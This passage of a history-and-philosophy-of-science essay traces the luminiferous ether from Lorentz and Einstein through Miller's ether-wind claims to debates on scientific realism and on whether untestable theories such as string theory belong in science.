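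Einstein proposed that this difference does not exist. His first postulate was that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. The second was that light in empty space always travels at the speed c, whatever the motion of its source. Together they imply that all such observers measure the same speed for the same ray of light, even if one is moving in the same direction as the light and another is moving toward it. Resolving this apparent contradiction requires asking how people at different places agree on the time. Einstein defined it by the exchange of light signals, as Poincaré had, and showed that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. They also disagree about the length of a moving rod, because measuring it requires marking both ends at the same moment.

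From the two postulates Einstein derived the equations that Lorentz had reached from a theory of matter. He knew Lorentz's book of 1895 but not the paper of 1904. He kept Maxwell's equations unchanged and showed that they hold equally for every uniformly moving observer, so his theory did not need a medium at rest. In his introduction he wrote that a luminiferous ether would prove "superfluous", but he did not say that anyone had refuted it.

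The three experiments in the table come out simply. The interferometer is at rest relative to the laboratory, and light travels at c in both arms, so no shift is to be expected. Aberration follows from the rule by which two observers convert the direction of a ray. Fizeau's result follows from the rule for adding speeds. If light travels at c/n through water and the water moves at v in the same direction, its speed relative to the ground is

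(c/n + v) / (1 + v/nc) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²),

leaving out terms too small to detect. This is Fresnel's formula. The German physicist Max von Laue pointed out in 1907 that it follows from Einstein's rule. The water in Fizeau's tubes moved at 7 metres per second and the light gained about 3, because speeds do not simply add. Nothing drags anything. Lorentz had already obtained the same formula from an ether that never moves.

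Torretti notes that people have read Fizeau's experiment as confirming the theories of Fresnel, Lorentz and Einstein. Poincaré said in 1900 that the experiment made him feel he was touching the ether with his finger.

### No experiment can choose between them

Lorentz and Einstein used the same equations, so they predicted the same result for every experiment. Paul Ehrenfest, who succeeded Lorentz as professor at Leiden, argued in a lecture published in 1913 that no experiment could, in principle, decide between the theory with an ether and the theory without one. Torretti reports that Lorentz was in the audience and raised no objection.

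Ehrenfest (1912), in *Zur Frage nach der Entbehrlichkeit des Lichtäthers* ("On the Question of Whether the Light Ether Is Dispensable"), had already pointed out an awkward consequence of giving up the ether. He quoted Einstein's 1909 statement that light is not a state of a medium but something independent that its source sends out, as in Newton's theory. Light of this kind might be expected to share the source's motion, as it does in Ritz's theory, but Einstein required its speed to be independent of the source, as it is for a wave in an ether. Ehrenfest remarked that if physicists tested Ritz's theory against Lorentz's ether theory, believers in relativity would have to hope that the ether theory won.

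Ritz's emission theory was a serious rival, and Michelson and Morley's result was consistent with it. In this theory, light leaves a lamp at c in every direction relative to the lamp, so an instrument that carries its own lamp would show no change as it turned. Weinstein argues that Einstein leaned towards an emission theory before 1905 and gave it up chiefly because of Fizeau's experiment.

In 1913 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter used double stars to test whether the speed of light depends on the motion of its source. If light from a star moving towards the earth travelled faster, it would overtake light the star had sent out earlier while moving away, and the orbits would look badly distorted, but they do not. Physicists took this as conclusive, but Martínez finds that the evidence was weaker than they thought. Gas between the stars absorbs and re-emits the light, which may remove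 any effect of the source's motion long before the light reaches a telescope. Physicists did not properly exclude Ritz's idea until 1964, when they timed gamma rays from particles moving at nearly the speed of light.

No experiment can decide between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, so any reason for preferring one must be of another kind. Jennings (2018), in *The Scientific Method*, holds that scientists can choose between models with identical predictions only by simplicity or a similar criterion, and that they reject assumptions with no testable consequences as unnecessary. His example is the claim that God recently created the world complete with fossils and other signs of great age, which no observation can refute, just as none can refute Lorentz's ether.

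The comparison is a little unfair to Lorentz, whose ether began as a working part of his theory and became unnecessary only when the theory succeeded. Lorentz maintained until his death that his version was as good as Einstein's, and its predictions were just as good. Reignier proposes calling the theory the Lorentz-Poincaré-Einstein theory of relativity, with one formulation that includes an ether and one that doesn't.

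Einstein's theory is preferable to Lorentz's for a better reason than simplicity. To explain why the ether could not be detected, Lorentz had to assume that motion changes every kind of force exactly as it changes electric forces. Nothing in his theory explains why it should. Michel Janssen, who otherwise defends Lorentz, has made this objection in detail. In Einstein's theory the agreement follows from the structure of space and time, so any force that physicists discover later must also conform. A force that did not would refute Einstein's theory, whereas Lorentz could have dropped his assumption about that force and kept the ether.

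### Was the contraction ad hoc?

Philosophers have used the contraction hypothesis as the standard example of a bad repair to a theory. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and only restored agreement between theory and experiment.

Adolf Grünbaum answered in 1959 that contraction alone is testable. In the Michelson-Morley experiment the arms had equal lengths, but suppose their lengths are L₁ and L₂. If contraction is the only effect of motion, the beams return at times that differ by

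2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²)).

Turning the instrument makes no difference to this, but a change in its speed does, and the earth's speed through the ether should vary with the seasons. A change from v₁ to v₂ should move the fringes by

(L₁ − L₂)(v₂² − v₁²) / (λc²)

of a band. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published this experiment in 1932. Their arms differed by about 16 centimetres, and they photographed the fringes over months at a carefully controlled temperature. If the sun moved through the ether at 300 kilometres per second, the shift over half a year could reach about an eighth of a band. They found no such effect, and concluded that the solar system could not be moving through the ether at more than about half the earth's orbital speed, unless something else was compensating.

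In Lorentz's complete theory, moving clocks also run slow by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), and so do the atoms in the lamp. The light takes longer to return, but the lamp emits fewer waves each second, so the beams still differ by the same number of waves. Einstein's theory gives the same result. Contraction without slow clocks fails the test, so the contraction hypothesis is falsifiable. Popper accepted this but replied that the hypothesis was less testable than relativity, and that being ad hoc is a matter of degree.

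Grünbaum was right about the logic, though nobody had thought of this test when Lorentz proposed the contraction. Popper's charge also fits the history badly. Rayleigh and Brace looked for a consequence of the contraction within twelve years of Lorentz's paper, and their failure to find it helped push him towards his 1904 theory. The hypothesis did much more than account for one result. It would have been worse science if Lorentz had only answered each failure separately.

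Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by "ad hoc". Torretti thinks it unfair to fault a hypothesis for being designed to explain a particular result, since scientists usually arrive at hypotheses that way. Einstein's complaint in 1907, as Janssen has pointed out, was instead that Lorentz had devised the contraction to save an ether that physics did not need. That criticism applies just as well to a hypothesis with many testable consequences, and it could be made only once there was a theory without an ether.

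Janssen defends Lorentz by pointing to his work after 1895, when he stopped adding the contraction as a separate claim and derived it from a general assumption about how matter behaves in motion. This assumption also covered the later experiments. But Lorentz admitted to Einstein in 1915 that in 1892 he had found the hypothesis first and the physical argument shortly afterwards. He regretted not emphasizing the argument more from the start, because the hypothesis would then have looked less ad hoc. FitzGerald has a better claim to having had the reason first, since he was already asking how motion affects molecular forces in January 1889. But he too was trying to explain a result he already knew.

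### How the experiment became crucial

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that no experiment is crucial when scientists perform it. Scientists work in long research programmes, each with a core of claims that they protect by adjusting other claims. A failed prediction is one of many problems, and they may reasonably set it aside while the programme is producing new results. If a rival programme replaces the first, people years later call one of the old failures a crucial experiment.

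The ether fits this account well. Michelson and Morley thought they had learned something about how the ether moves. Lorentz spent five years looking for an explanation of their null result, but his research did not stall. In 1896 his Leiden colleague Pieter Zeeman discovered that a magnet splits the lines in a spectrum. Lorentz explained the effect that year with his theory of electrons, and the two men shared the 1902 Nobel Prize for this work. A physicist who gave up the ether theory in 1890 because of one null result would have abandoned one of the most productive theories of the next decade, with nothing to put in its place.

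Lakatos goes too far if he implies that the result meant little at the time. It ruled out a combination of claims that most specialists held, and it worried the best of them. But physicists in 1887 lacked an alternative that would have let them read the result as evidence against the ether.

The historian Gerald Holton concluded in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment* (1969) that the experiment had played at most a small and indirect part in leading Einstein to relativity, contrary to what textbooks used to say. He drew on Einstein's letters, papers and recollections. Einstein's 1905 paper mentions only unsuccessful attempts to detect the earth's motion relative to the "light medium" and does not name Michelson. In 1950 Einstein told the physicist Robert Shankland that aberration and Fizeau's experiment had influenced him most, and that "they were enough".

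Einstein's recollections of the matter varied, but he must have known of the null result in some form, since Lorentz discussed it at length in the book he had read. Weinstein describes a cluster of experiments, along with the magnet and coil, that together made the ether theory hard for Einstein to accept. The null result mattered much more to Lorentz, and through him to the equations. It probably also mattered to physicists deciding whether to follow Einstein. Torretti thinks that without it they would have gone on believing that Fizeau had found nearly direct evidence of the ether.

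### The man who found a wind

One physicist, Dayton Miller, kept finding an ether wind. He had worked with Morley in Cleveland on more sensitive versions of the experiment in the early 1900s. In 1921 he took an interferometer to the top of Mount Wilson in California, where, as Michelson and Morley had suggested in 1887, the ether might flow more freely than at sea level. Each beam travelled about 64 metres, so a wind of 30 kilometres per second should have moved the fringes by more than a whole band. He found shifts of only about a twelfth of a band, which corresponds to a wind of 8 kilometres per second. He also repeated the measurements in different seasons, which Michelson and Morley had planned to do but never did. By 1933 he had concluded that the solar system was moving at about 200 kilometres per second towards the southern sky and that the earth dragged most of the nearby ether along.

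In 1925 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Dayton Miller a prize for his work reporting an ether wind, and Einstein wrote that year that relativity in its existing form would fail if others confirmed the result. Kennedy in 1926, K. K. Illingworth in 1927 and Georg Joos in 1930 used instruments better protected against temperature changes and found no wind. Joos could have detected a wind as slow as about 1.5 kilometres per second.

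Most physicists disbelieved Miller's Mount Wilson result before anyone could say what had gone wrong, because it conflicted with other experiments and with a theory that was succeeding elsewhere. In 1955, fourteen years after Miller's death, his former student Shankland and three colleagues reanalysed his records. They attributed part of the variation to chance errors in reading the fringes and the rest to slight temperature differences across the hut. Gezari, who is sceptical of much of the evidence for relativity, also reports that their analysis discredited Miller's claims. Their explanation is plausible, since Michelson had calculated in 1881 that a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms would swamp the effect he was looking for.

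Miller's wind and the null result of 1887 were both single findings that contradicted a successful theory, and in each case most physicists kept the theory and looked for another explanation. With Miller they were right, and they had good grounds even before 1955, because other people could repeat his experiment and had done so without finding a wind. Later experiments, which replaced the interferometer's arms with lasers and resonating cavities, have shown that any difference in the speed of light between directions is less than about one part in 10¹⁷, a billion times smaller than the effect Michelson and Morley set out to find.

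## 1959 to the present: did the success of optics justify belief in the ether?

Physicists gave up the ether after 1905 but kept the wave optics that had persuaded them to believe in it. They still calculate diffraction by Fresnel's method of adding waves. Maxwell said the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. So evidence that is still good led nearly every expert to believe in something that does not exist. Philosophers have used the case to argue about how far to believe in the unseen things that today's successful theories describe.

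### Can success show that a theory is true?

Scientific realists hold that the best current theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave their main argument in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle." John Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, uses the bright spot to show the appeal of this argument. It is hard to believe that Fresnel's theory could correctly predict something so odd and be quite wrong about what light is.

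Worrall points out that nobody can refuse to reason this way, and borrows an example from Poincaré. Kepler found that all the positions of a planet recorded by the astronomer Tycho Brahe lay on one ellipse. Kepler did not suppose that Tycho had happened to look only when the planet was crossing that ellipse. Anyone who accepts a general law from a limited number of observations rules out the same kind of coincidence.

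Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tested the realists' argument against history. He counted a theory as successful if it explains a wide range of facts and makes correct predictions. A term refers if it names something that exists. He listed a dozen theories that had once been successful although their central terms referred to nothing, among them the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the heat fluid caloric, and both the optical and the electromagnetic ether. The optical ether was his best case. In the 1830s and 1840s physicists used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarization, and the theory had correctly predicted the bright spot. Laudan wrote of this record, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!"

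He also argued that a theory can be about real things and still fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists abandoned atoms because the atomic theory explained so little, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents also did badly for some thirty years. A neutral observer in 1840 who judged theories by their results would have believed in the ether before atoms.

Worrall thinks most of Laudan's list proves nothing, because the theories on it never predicted anything that their authors had not built in. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy gives the planets' backward loops correctly, but only because astronomers chose the sizes and speeds of its circles to produce them. After removing such cases, Worrall finds one theory left, the wave theory of light in an elastic medium. He also concedes that even a few radically false theories that made striking, correct predictions would refute the claim that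 a false theory could make such predictions only by a miracle. So the general argument for trusting successful theories depends heavily on what one says about the ether.

### The ether as another name for the field

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), answered Laudan by arguing that the word "ether" did refer to something. On their account, a word refers to whatever plays the causal role its users gave it. The electromagnetic field now plays the role that physicists once gave the ether, so, they wrote, "'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field all along". Physicists similarly say that John Dalton was talking about atoms, though no atom fits his description. As a fallback for realists, Hardin and Rosenberg argued that a theory may be roughly true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Their example was Mendel's theory of heredity, since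 modern biology has no single thing that matches Mendel's idea of a gene.

Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, replied that the rule about causal roles is far too permissive. Aristotle said that heavy bodies fall because they seek their natural place, Descartes said that whirling matter pushes them down, and Newton said that the earth attracts them. All three were explaining why things fall, but that does not mean Aristotle and Descartes were unknowingly referring to Newton's gravity.

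Philip Kitcher's version is more careful, because it lets the same word refer on some occasions and not on others. When Fresnel used "light wave" to mean light, whatever it may be, he was referring to electromagnetic waves, but when he meant a vibration of the ether's molecules, he was referring to nothing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, thinks this lets Fresnel's words refer to something real but gives up on defending his beliefs. People who ask whether to trust a theory want to know whether its account of what we can't observe is right. If Victorian physicists were talking about the field, they were wrong about nearly everything they said of it, including that it was a material.

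They were also wrong about the property that Michelson and Morley tried to measure. An ether has a state of motion, so the earth must have some speed relative to it. The earth has no speed relative to the electromagnetic field in empty space, so the field is a poor candidate for what the two men were looking for.

### Equations that outlived the medium

Worrall proposed in 1989 that a successful theory may be wrong about what things are and right about how they are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted a position that did justice both to the success of science and to its record of discarded theories, and his main example was the change from Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's field. On this view, physicists who believed in the ether were right about the relations that their equations expressed, and those equations survived the change.

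Fresnel's laws of reflection show what he means. Light strikes a piece of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at a smaller angle r. The fraction of the light that the surface reflects is

sin²(i − r) / sin²(i + r) for one polarization, and tan²(i − r) / tan²(i + r) for the other.

For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, the angle of refraction r is about 28 degrees, and the surface reflects about 9 per cent of one polarization and less than 1 per cent of the other. Fresnel derived the laws that give these percentages by reasoning about how the ether vibrates on each side of the surface. Maxwell's theory gives the same laws, but in it the vibrations are in electric and magnetic fields, and the laws follow from how those fields have to match at the surface.

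The history of the ether models supports Worrall's reading. Fresnel's equations were right, although no ordinary solid, including Green's, would obey them. Physicists in the 1840s therefore already had much better evidence for the equations than for any particular medium.

Critics doubt that the survival of old equations shows so much. Stathis Psillos, whom Stemeroff (2022) quotes, warned that it might be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice", since physicists may keep equations because they work and save effort. Kyle Stanford objects that an equation can survive without describing anything basic. In 1897 Francis Galton published a law of heredity in which, on each side of the family, the parent contributes 1/4 of a person's inheritance, the grandparents together 1/8, the generation before them 1/16, and so on. Modern genetics still gives such fractions as averages over a large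 population that breeds freely, but geneticists do not think inheritance works that way.

That objection is weak against Fresnel's laws of reflection, which textbooks still use for their original purpose. But Worrall's view, even if right, does not justify belief in the ether. It implies that a physicist in 1850 should have believed the equations and suspended judgement on the medium, which is close to what John Stuart Mill had advised in 1843.

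### Which parts earned the credit?

Psillos tried to save more than the equations. He and Kitcher argued that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory needed to produce it, so realists need not defend the rest. Laudan had already pointed out that this kind of reply gives up an idea realists had relied on, that evidence for a theory is evidence for everything in it, including its deepest claims about unseen things. If tests support only some parts of a theory, those deep claims may be the untested ones.

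Psillos argued that "ether" referred to what we now call the electromagnetic field. The wave theory needed something with a dynamical structure that could carry light, and he called the properties this required the core description of the ether. The electromagnetic field has those properties. In his view it doesn't matter that the field isn't a material, because the core description didn't require one.

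Kyle Stanford replied that Maxwell thought the ether was indispensable. At the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), Maxwell insisted that when energy has left one body and not yet reached another, there must be "a medium or substance in which the energy exists." Other scientists made similar mistakes about their own theories. Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a subtle fluid that pushes the particles of bodies apart. In 1892 the biologist August Weismann argued that cells could differ only if each kind received a different portion of the hereditary material, but almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes. The parts of a theory responsible for its success are easy to identify once its successor is known. But if the best experts misjudged which of their own assumptions were indispensable, present-day scientists may be misjudging theirs.

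This is a strong argument, but the record on the ether is more mixed than Maxwell's remark suggests. Young, Fresnel and Mill each separated the laws of light from some assumption about its nature. They could all have used a simple check that requires no knowledge of the future: remove an assumption and see whether the calculation still works. Maxwell was reporting what he could not conceive, and his equations of 1864 did not specify what the medium was. So someone in the nineteenth century could have told that the calculations in much of optics did not need a material ether. Hardly anyone did, which supports Stanford's doubts about relying on scientists' own judgement.

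The check identifies assumptions that earned no credit, but it does not prove that the remaining ones are true. Juha Saatsi (2005) therefore recommends belief only in the properties that produce a theory's success, which things of quite different kinds could have. For light, these would include a strength that can be positive or negative and a direction across the ray. An ether could have these properties, and so can a field. Realists have not agreed on any of these proposals. *Small-r realism* (2026) supports realism but says that finding a precise version of it has long been a problem.

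### Was the ether a premise?

Laudan and Torretti disagree about what the ether contributed to the wave theory's successes. Laudan counted the bright spot as a success for the ether. In another 1981 work he argued that the success of wave optics, and of the ether with it, revived the method of hypothesis, in which scientists accept unobservable causes if the predictions drawn from them come true. Torretti agrees that wave optics inspired John Herschel to take this attitude, but could find no passage in which Whewell, the method's chief defender, connects it with the ether. Whewell even listed Cauchy's ether among several "precarious hypotheses". Torretti's main objection is that the ether "certainly did not occur as a premise" when physicists deduced the new phenomena, and that it instead reconciled the mathematics with the prejudices of the time.

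The calculation of the bright spot supports his view. It uses only Fresnel's rules that each point of a wave front sends out new waves and that these waves add with their signs, and no medium appears in it.

Laudan could answer that the ether gave a reason to expect these rules to hold. When a particle of an elastic material moves, it pulls on its neighbours, so each point becomes a source of new waves, and small movements in such a material add together. Without an ether, Fresnel could have said only that the rules fit the observations. The ether was therefore part of the explanation of the bright spot, though not of the deduction. But a satisfying explanation can be false, and anything else that obeys the same rules would produce the same spot.

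Torretti's point does not cover all of Fresnel's predictions. Fresnel derived partial drag from an assumption about the ether's density inside matter, and Fizeau's experiment with moving water roughly confirmed the predicted amount. A false claim about an unseen material had led to a correct and surprising number, which is a harder case for realists than the bright spot.

They can answer that, as Veltmann showed, only Fresnel's fraction hides the earth's motion, whatever the ether is doing inside the glass. The credit for the fraction's success could go to the principle that only relative motion matters, which physicists still accept, and not to the dense ether. But Veltmann published in 1873, twenty-two years after Fizeau's experiment, and a physicist in 1851 would naturally have given the credit to Fresnel's ether.

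### How far the bright spot could raise belief in the ether

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the belief in the ether came from the evidence and how much from an assumption. Suppose that a physicist in 1817 gives the wave theory a probability of 0.2. He thinks that if light is a wave there is almost certainly an ether, and puts that at 0.95. If light is not a wave he gives the ether 0.1, since Newton had combined particles with an ether. His probability for the ether is then

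0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27.

He now works out how likely a bright spot is. He gives it 0.95 if light is a wave and 0.05 if it is not, whether or not there is an ether. Arago sees the spot. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the wave theory rises to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 = 0.826,

and the ether rises to

0.826 × 0.95 + 0.174 × 0.1 = 0.80.

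The physicist has gone from doubting the ether to being fairly confident of it, and his arithmetic is correct. But the experiment tested only whether light is a wave. He assumed a probability that light waves need a medium, and a different probability would change his confidence in the ether.

| Chance of an ether if light is a wave | Ether before the spot | Ether after the spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
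| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, he thinks waves need a medium no more than particles do, so the bright spot doesn't change the probability he gives the ether. In the first row, later successes such as Hamilton's cone of light would raise his probability for the wave theory towards 1, but could never raise his probability for the ether above 0.95. That was the probability he gave to an ether existing if light is a wave, before anyone had done an experiment, and no diffraction experiment would ever test it.

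Worrall would object to the starting figure of 0.2. He illustrates the problem with a medical test. If one person in a million has a disease, and the test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for one healthy person in a thousand, then testing a million people will produce one true alarm and about a thousand false ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about one chance in a thousand of being ill. In the same way, a physicist who gave the wave theory a probability of only 0.01 at the start would raise it to just 0.16 after the bright spot. Nobody can count how many possible theories of light are true the way doctors can count how many people have a disease, so Worrall thinks it is a mistake to turn the argument from success into a calculation at all.

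He also cites a construction by Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of probability theory. Suppose that a theory says y = f(x) and correctly predicts the value of y at one point, x₀. Then

y = f(x) + (x − x₀) g(x)

predicts the same value there, because the added term is zero at x₀, and it can disagree with the original theory everywhere else. Since g can be almost any function, every successful prediction has endless rivals behind it, and scientists must have some other reason for ignoring them. These are good reasons not to read 0.80 as a measurement of anything. They do not affect the dependence on the assumed link, which holds for any starting figures.

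The best reason to assign the ether a high probability was that every familiar wave travelled in some material. This was real evidence, but it came from a biased sample. People had recognised waves in water, air and strings by seeing or feeling the material move. They could not have found a wave without a material that way, so the lack of known examples was only weak evidence that no such waves exist.

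### What a nineteenth-century physicist could reasonably have believed

By 1850 physicists had excellent grounds for thinking that light varies regularly along its path, that this variation is at right angles to the ray, and that two beams can cancel each other. They had good grounds for thinking that something between the lamp and the eye is changing while the light is on its way. Votsis calls an idea like this last one a placeholder, a bare claim that something is responsible for a set of phenomena. It was very likely to be true because it had so little content. Scientists can test such a claim only after adding details, any of which could be wrong.

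Before 1846, when nobody had described an alternative, it was reasonable to think that whatever carried light was a material with a density and a stiffness. That opinion perhaps deserved better than even odds. Faraday's vibrating lines of force should have lowered those odds a little, and Maxwell's equations of 1864 should have lowered them more. But physicists who gave up the material still had to say what the speed of light was relative to, and until 1905 they had no good answer. In the 1870s it was still defensible to think a material ether probable, but Maxwell was not justified in writing that "there can be no doubt" about it.

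The detailed models deserved hardly any belief. In ten years Cauchy alone produced two theories of light in crystals and three of reflection. Nearly all of them gave correct or almost correct formulas, but most contradicted one another. A physicist could admire them and calculate with them, but at most one could be right about the ether.

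## 2014 to the present: may science work on what it cannot test?

Cauchy, Green and MacCullagh could reasonably spend years on models of the ether that deserved hardly any belief. Some physicists think that a hypothesis with no prospect of a test does not belong in science at all, even as something to work on. This dispute intensified in 2014 over string theory and the multiverse, the idea that space far beyond the reach of telescopes contains regions with different physical laws.

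### The case for demanding a test

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, a rule that grew out of his frustration with the psychology of Freud and Adler and with Marxist accounts of history. Whatever a patient did, a Freudian could explain it afterwards. In a 1953 lecture that Kragh quotes, Popper said that a good scientific theory "is a prohibition: it forbids certain things to happen". Fresnel's stationary ether met this standard in 1887, because it ruled out what Michelson and Morley saw, provided that solid bodies keep their shape as they move through it. The eighteenth-century ethers did not meet it, because their supporters introduced a new variety for every puzzle and so ruled out no observation.

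Popper did not tell people to drop every untestable idea. He wrote that "What was a metaphysical idea yesterday can become a testable theory tomorrow". He also saw a limited place for dogmatism, since someone who gives up a theory too easily never finds out what it can do. His rule separates science from non-science but does not settle whether an untestable idea deserves more work.

In *Defend the integrity of physics* (*Nature*, December 2014), the cosmologists Ellis and Silk objected to colleagues who held that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested by experiment. String theory relies on supersymmetry, which gives every known kind of particle an undiscovered partner. The Large Hadron Collider had found no partners, but supporters could always say that the partners were too heavy for the machine. Ellis and Silk thought the multiverse was worse. If every combination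 of physical constants occurs somewhere, the theory can explain whatever astronomers measure here.

Ellis and Silk warned that elegant ideas have often led physicists astray when data were scarce, and one of their examples was Kelvin's vortex atom. They also feared that public trust would suffer, because pseudoscientists could claim any exemption from testing that physicists granted themselves. They said the issue comes down to asking what possible evidence would persuade you that a theory is wrong. If there is none, they argued, the theory is not scientific.

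Some of their examples prove less than they seem to. The steady-state theory, in which the universe has always looked much as it does now, was testable, and observations refuted it. The same is true of SU(5), a scheme for unifying three of the forces of nature. These failures show that elegance is poor evidence, but not that physicists should avoid untestable theories, since both theories were testable.

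"What evidence would refute this?" is a good question, and the ether shows why people should ask it about one claim at a time. In 1850 a follower of Fresnel could easily have answered that Fresnel's partial drag would be refuted if a stream of water changed the speed of light by the wrong amount. Maxwell could not have answered the question about the ether in general. By Ellis and Silk's rule, partial drag was science and the bare existence of an ether was not. That seems right, but Victorian physicists treated the success of partial drag as support for the ether's existence.

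### Degrees of testability

The physicist Sean Carroll replied that falsifiability was never how scientists judged theories. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) keeps two ideas from Popper, that a theory should say something definite and that its purpose is to account for what people observe. He treats testability as a matter of degree and distinguishes five levels, most of which the ether has occupied.

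| Level of testability | Carroll's example | The ether |
|---|---|---|
| No conceivable observation could conflict with the theory | Freud's theory, as Popper saw it | The eighteenth-century ethers that could explain anything |
| People can imagine a test but can never do it | Other regions of a multiverse | No clear case |
| The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical | An accelerator the size of the galaxy | The ether wind, as Maxwell judged it in 1878 |
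| Tests can cover only part of the possible range | Dark energy that changes very slowly | Newton's ether, which he could always make thinner |
| Someone can do a definitive test | General relativity, if large masses did not bend light | Fresnel's stationary ether in 1887, if bodies keep their shape |

Carroll draws the important line between the first level and the other four. Theories on those four might be true, and he thinks it unscientific to rule out a way the world could be because people would find it hard to check. He thinks theories on the first level do not really describe any way the world could be. That does not fit Lorentz's ether after 1905. Lorentz described a world with one true state of rest, though it made no difference to anything anyone could observe.

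History should make people cautious about the third level. A claim that a test will never be practical is a forecast about instruments, and Maxwell, one of the best physicists of the century, got that forecast wrong. Within nine years of his article, Michelson and Morley had moved the ether wind from the third level to the fifth.

Carroll also points out that two theories can be equally falsifiable and fit the data equally well without deserving equal belief. His example is general relativity with an added rule that gravity will become repulsive in 2100. Nobody takes it seriously, although every observation so far agrees with it. Scientists judge theories by simplicity, scope and fit with other knowledge as well as by tests, and can express their judgment as a probability that rises and falls with the evidence.

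He thinks this has already happened to the multiverse. Empty space has an energy, called the cosmological constant, which is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple theoretical estimate. Many physicists used to assume that some unknown mechanism made it exactly zero. In 1987 Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varies between regions of a multiverse, and galaxies form only where it is small, then people should find a value that is small but not zero, and not far below the limit astronomers had already set. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which implies such a value. In his view, this discovery made the multiverse more probable, although nobody had seen another region.

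Ellis and Silk answer that the multiverse could have accommodated any value, and that other theories also explain a small one. The first point is unfair to Weinberg, who had said what to expect eleven years before the measurement. The second is fair, and the bright spot was weak evidence for the same reason, since it supported an ether only for those who already assumed that waves need one. The inference from Weinberg's argument to a multiverse is somewhat better supported, because the equations of many models of the early universe imply other regions, while no equation of wave optics ever implied a material ether. But those models are uncertain, and Carroll concedes that physicists a century from now may still put the probability of a multiverse anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

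### Reasons to work and reasons to trust

Physicists could avoid much of this argument by saying that they only work on string theory and do not claim that it is true. The philosopher Richard Dawid, whom Ellis and Silk were partly answering, does not think this is enough. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he grants that there are good reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with its truth. A young physicist may want a job in a popular field. A discipline may do best to work out the theory it has before looking for another, or to begin with the approach that is easiest to develop.

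He gives two reasons why such considerations settle little. They often conflict, since a new approach is sometimes more productive than an established one. They also make sense only if the available theories are about equally promising, and judging that requires asking how likely each is to be right. People also do fundamental physics to learn about the world, and learning that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs is worth something even if nobody ever proves it.

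The history of the ether gives some support to both sides of this debate. Cauchy used a molecular ether because it gave him equations, and that reason did not depend on whether the molecules were likely to exist. An unlikely hypothesis can be the best one to work on if it takes little effort to develop and would teach a great deal. But two decades of work on vortex atoms needed more justification, and the theory's supporters appealed to its beauty and prospects.

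Dawid proposes that evidence about the research itself can make a theory more probable without any test of its predictions. He calls this non-empirical confirmation. The name has caused trouble because many physicists take "confirmation" to mean proof, while Dawid means only an increase in probability. He also replaces truth with viability, which is agreement with all the data that anyone could collect within a stated range, such as up to a certain energy.

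That qualification matters for the ether because Fresnel's theory was viable for effects of the size of v/c but not for those of the size of v²/c². Physicists who trusted the theory were therefore right to do so only for the larger effects.

### Does more detail make a hypothesis testable?

Of the lessons drawn from the ether, Votsis's is the most favourable to untestable hypotheses. He argues that each detail scientists add to a claim about a hidden cause limits how that cause can behave, and that mathematics makes these limits precise, until an experiment could show the hypothesis to be false. The ether hypothesis went through this process and was rejected, which he counts as a success. He concludes that scientists should not throw out hidden entities before these "reach a certain level of maturity", and he thinks that critics of string theory have been too impatient.

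Fresnel's ether fits the description very well, since its details gave Fizeau a definite number to check 33 years later.

Maxwell's case is less clear-cut. He arrived at his equations by working out a hidden mechanism, and Hertz later tested them by producing the waves they predict. By then, however, the equations no longer depended on the mechanism.

Vortex atoms count against the lesson. The simplest version came closest to a test because it made a wrong prediction about the speed of sound. Later, more detailed versions were harder to test because their inventors could choose the details to remove each difficulty as it arose. Votsis describes something similar in the history of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought metals lost when they rusted or burned. Metals gain weight when this happens, so some defenders gave phlogiston a negative weight.

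Detail therefore helps a hypothesis only when something other than the awkward result determines that detail. Physicists knew the refractive index of water before Fizeau ran his moving-water experiment, but they had no value to look up for the thickness of a vortex ring.

Votsis also gives the ether a little too much credit for guiding experiments. Bradley was looking for parallax when he found aberration, and Arago thought light consisted of particles when he pointed his prism at the stars. Both results only later became evidence about the ether. But the experiments of Fizeau, Hoek and Michelson would have made no sense without the idea of an ether.

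He does not say how long maturity should take, and a fixed deadline would have been a mistake. Huygens published his ether in 1690, and Fresnel's partial drag came 128 years later. Few people worked on the ether in the meantime, so the wait did little harm. More people worked on vortex atoms, for about a quarter of a century. A better guide than age is whether recent work has produced specific results. By 1820 Young and Fresnel had measured wavelengths in several independent ways that agreed. In 1885 the supporters of vortex atoms still could not calculate the properties of a single element.

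### When nobody can find an alternative

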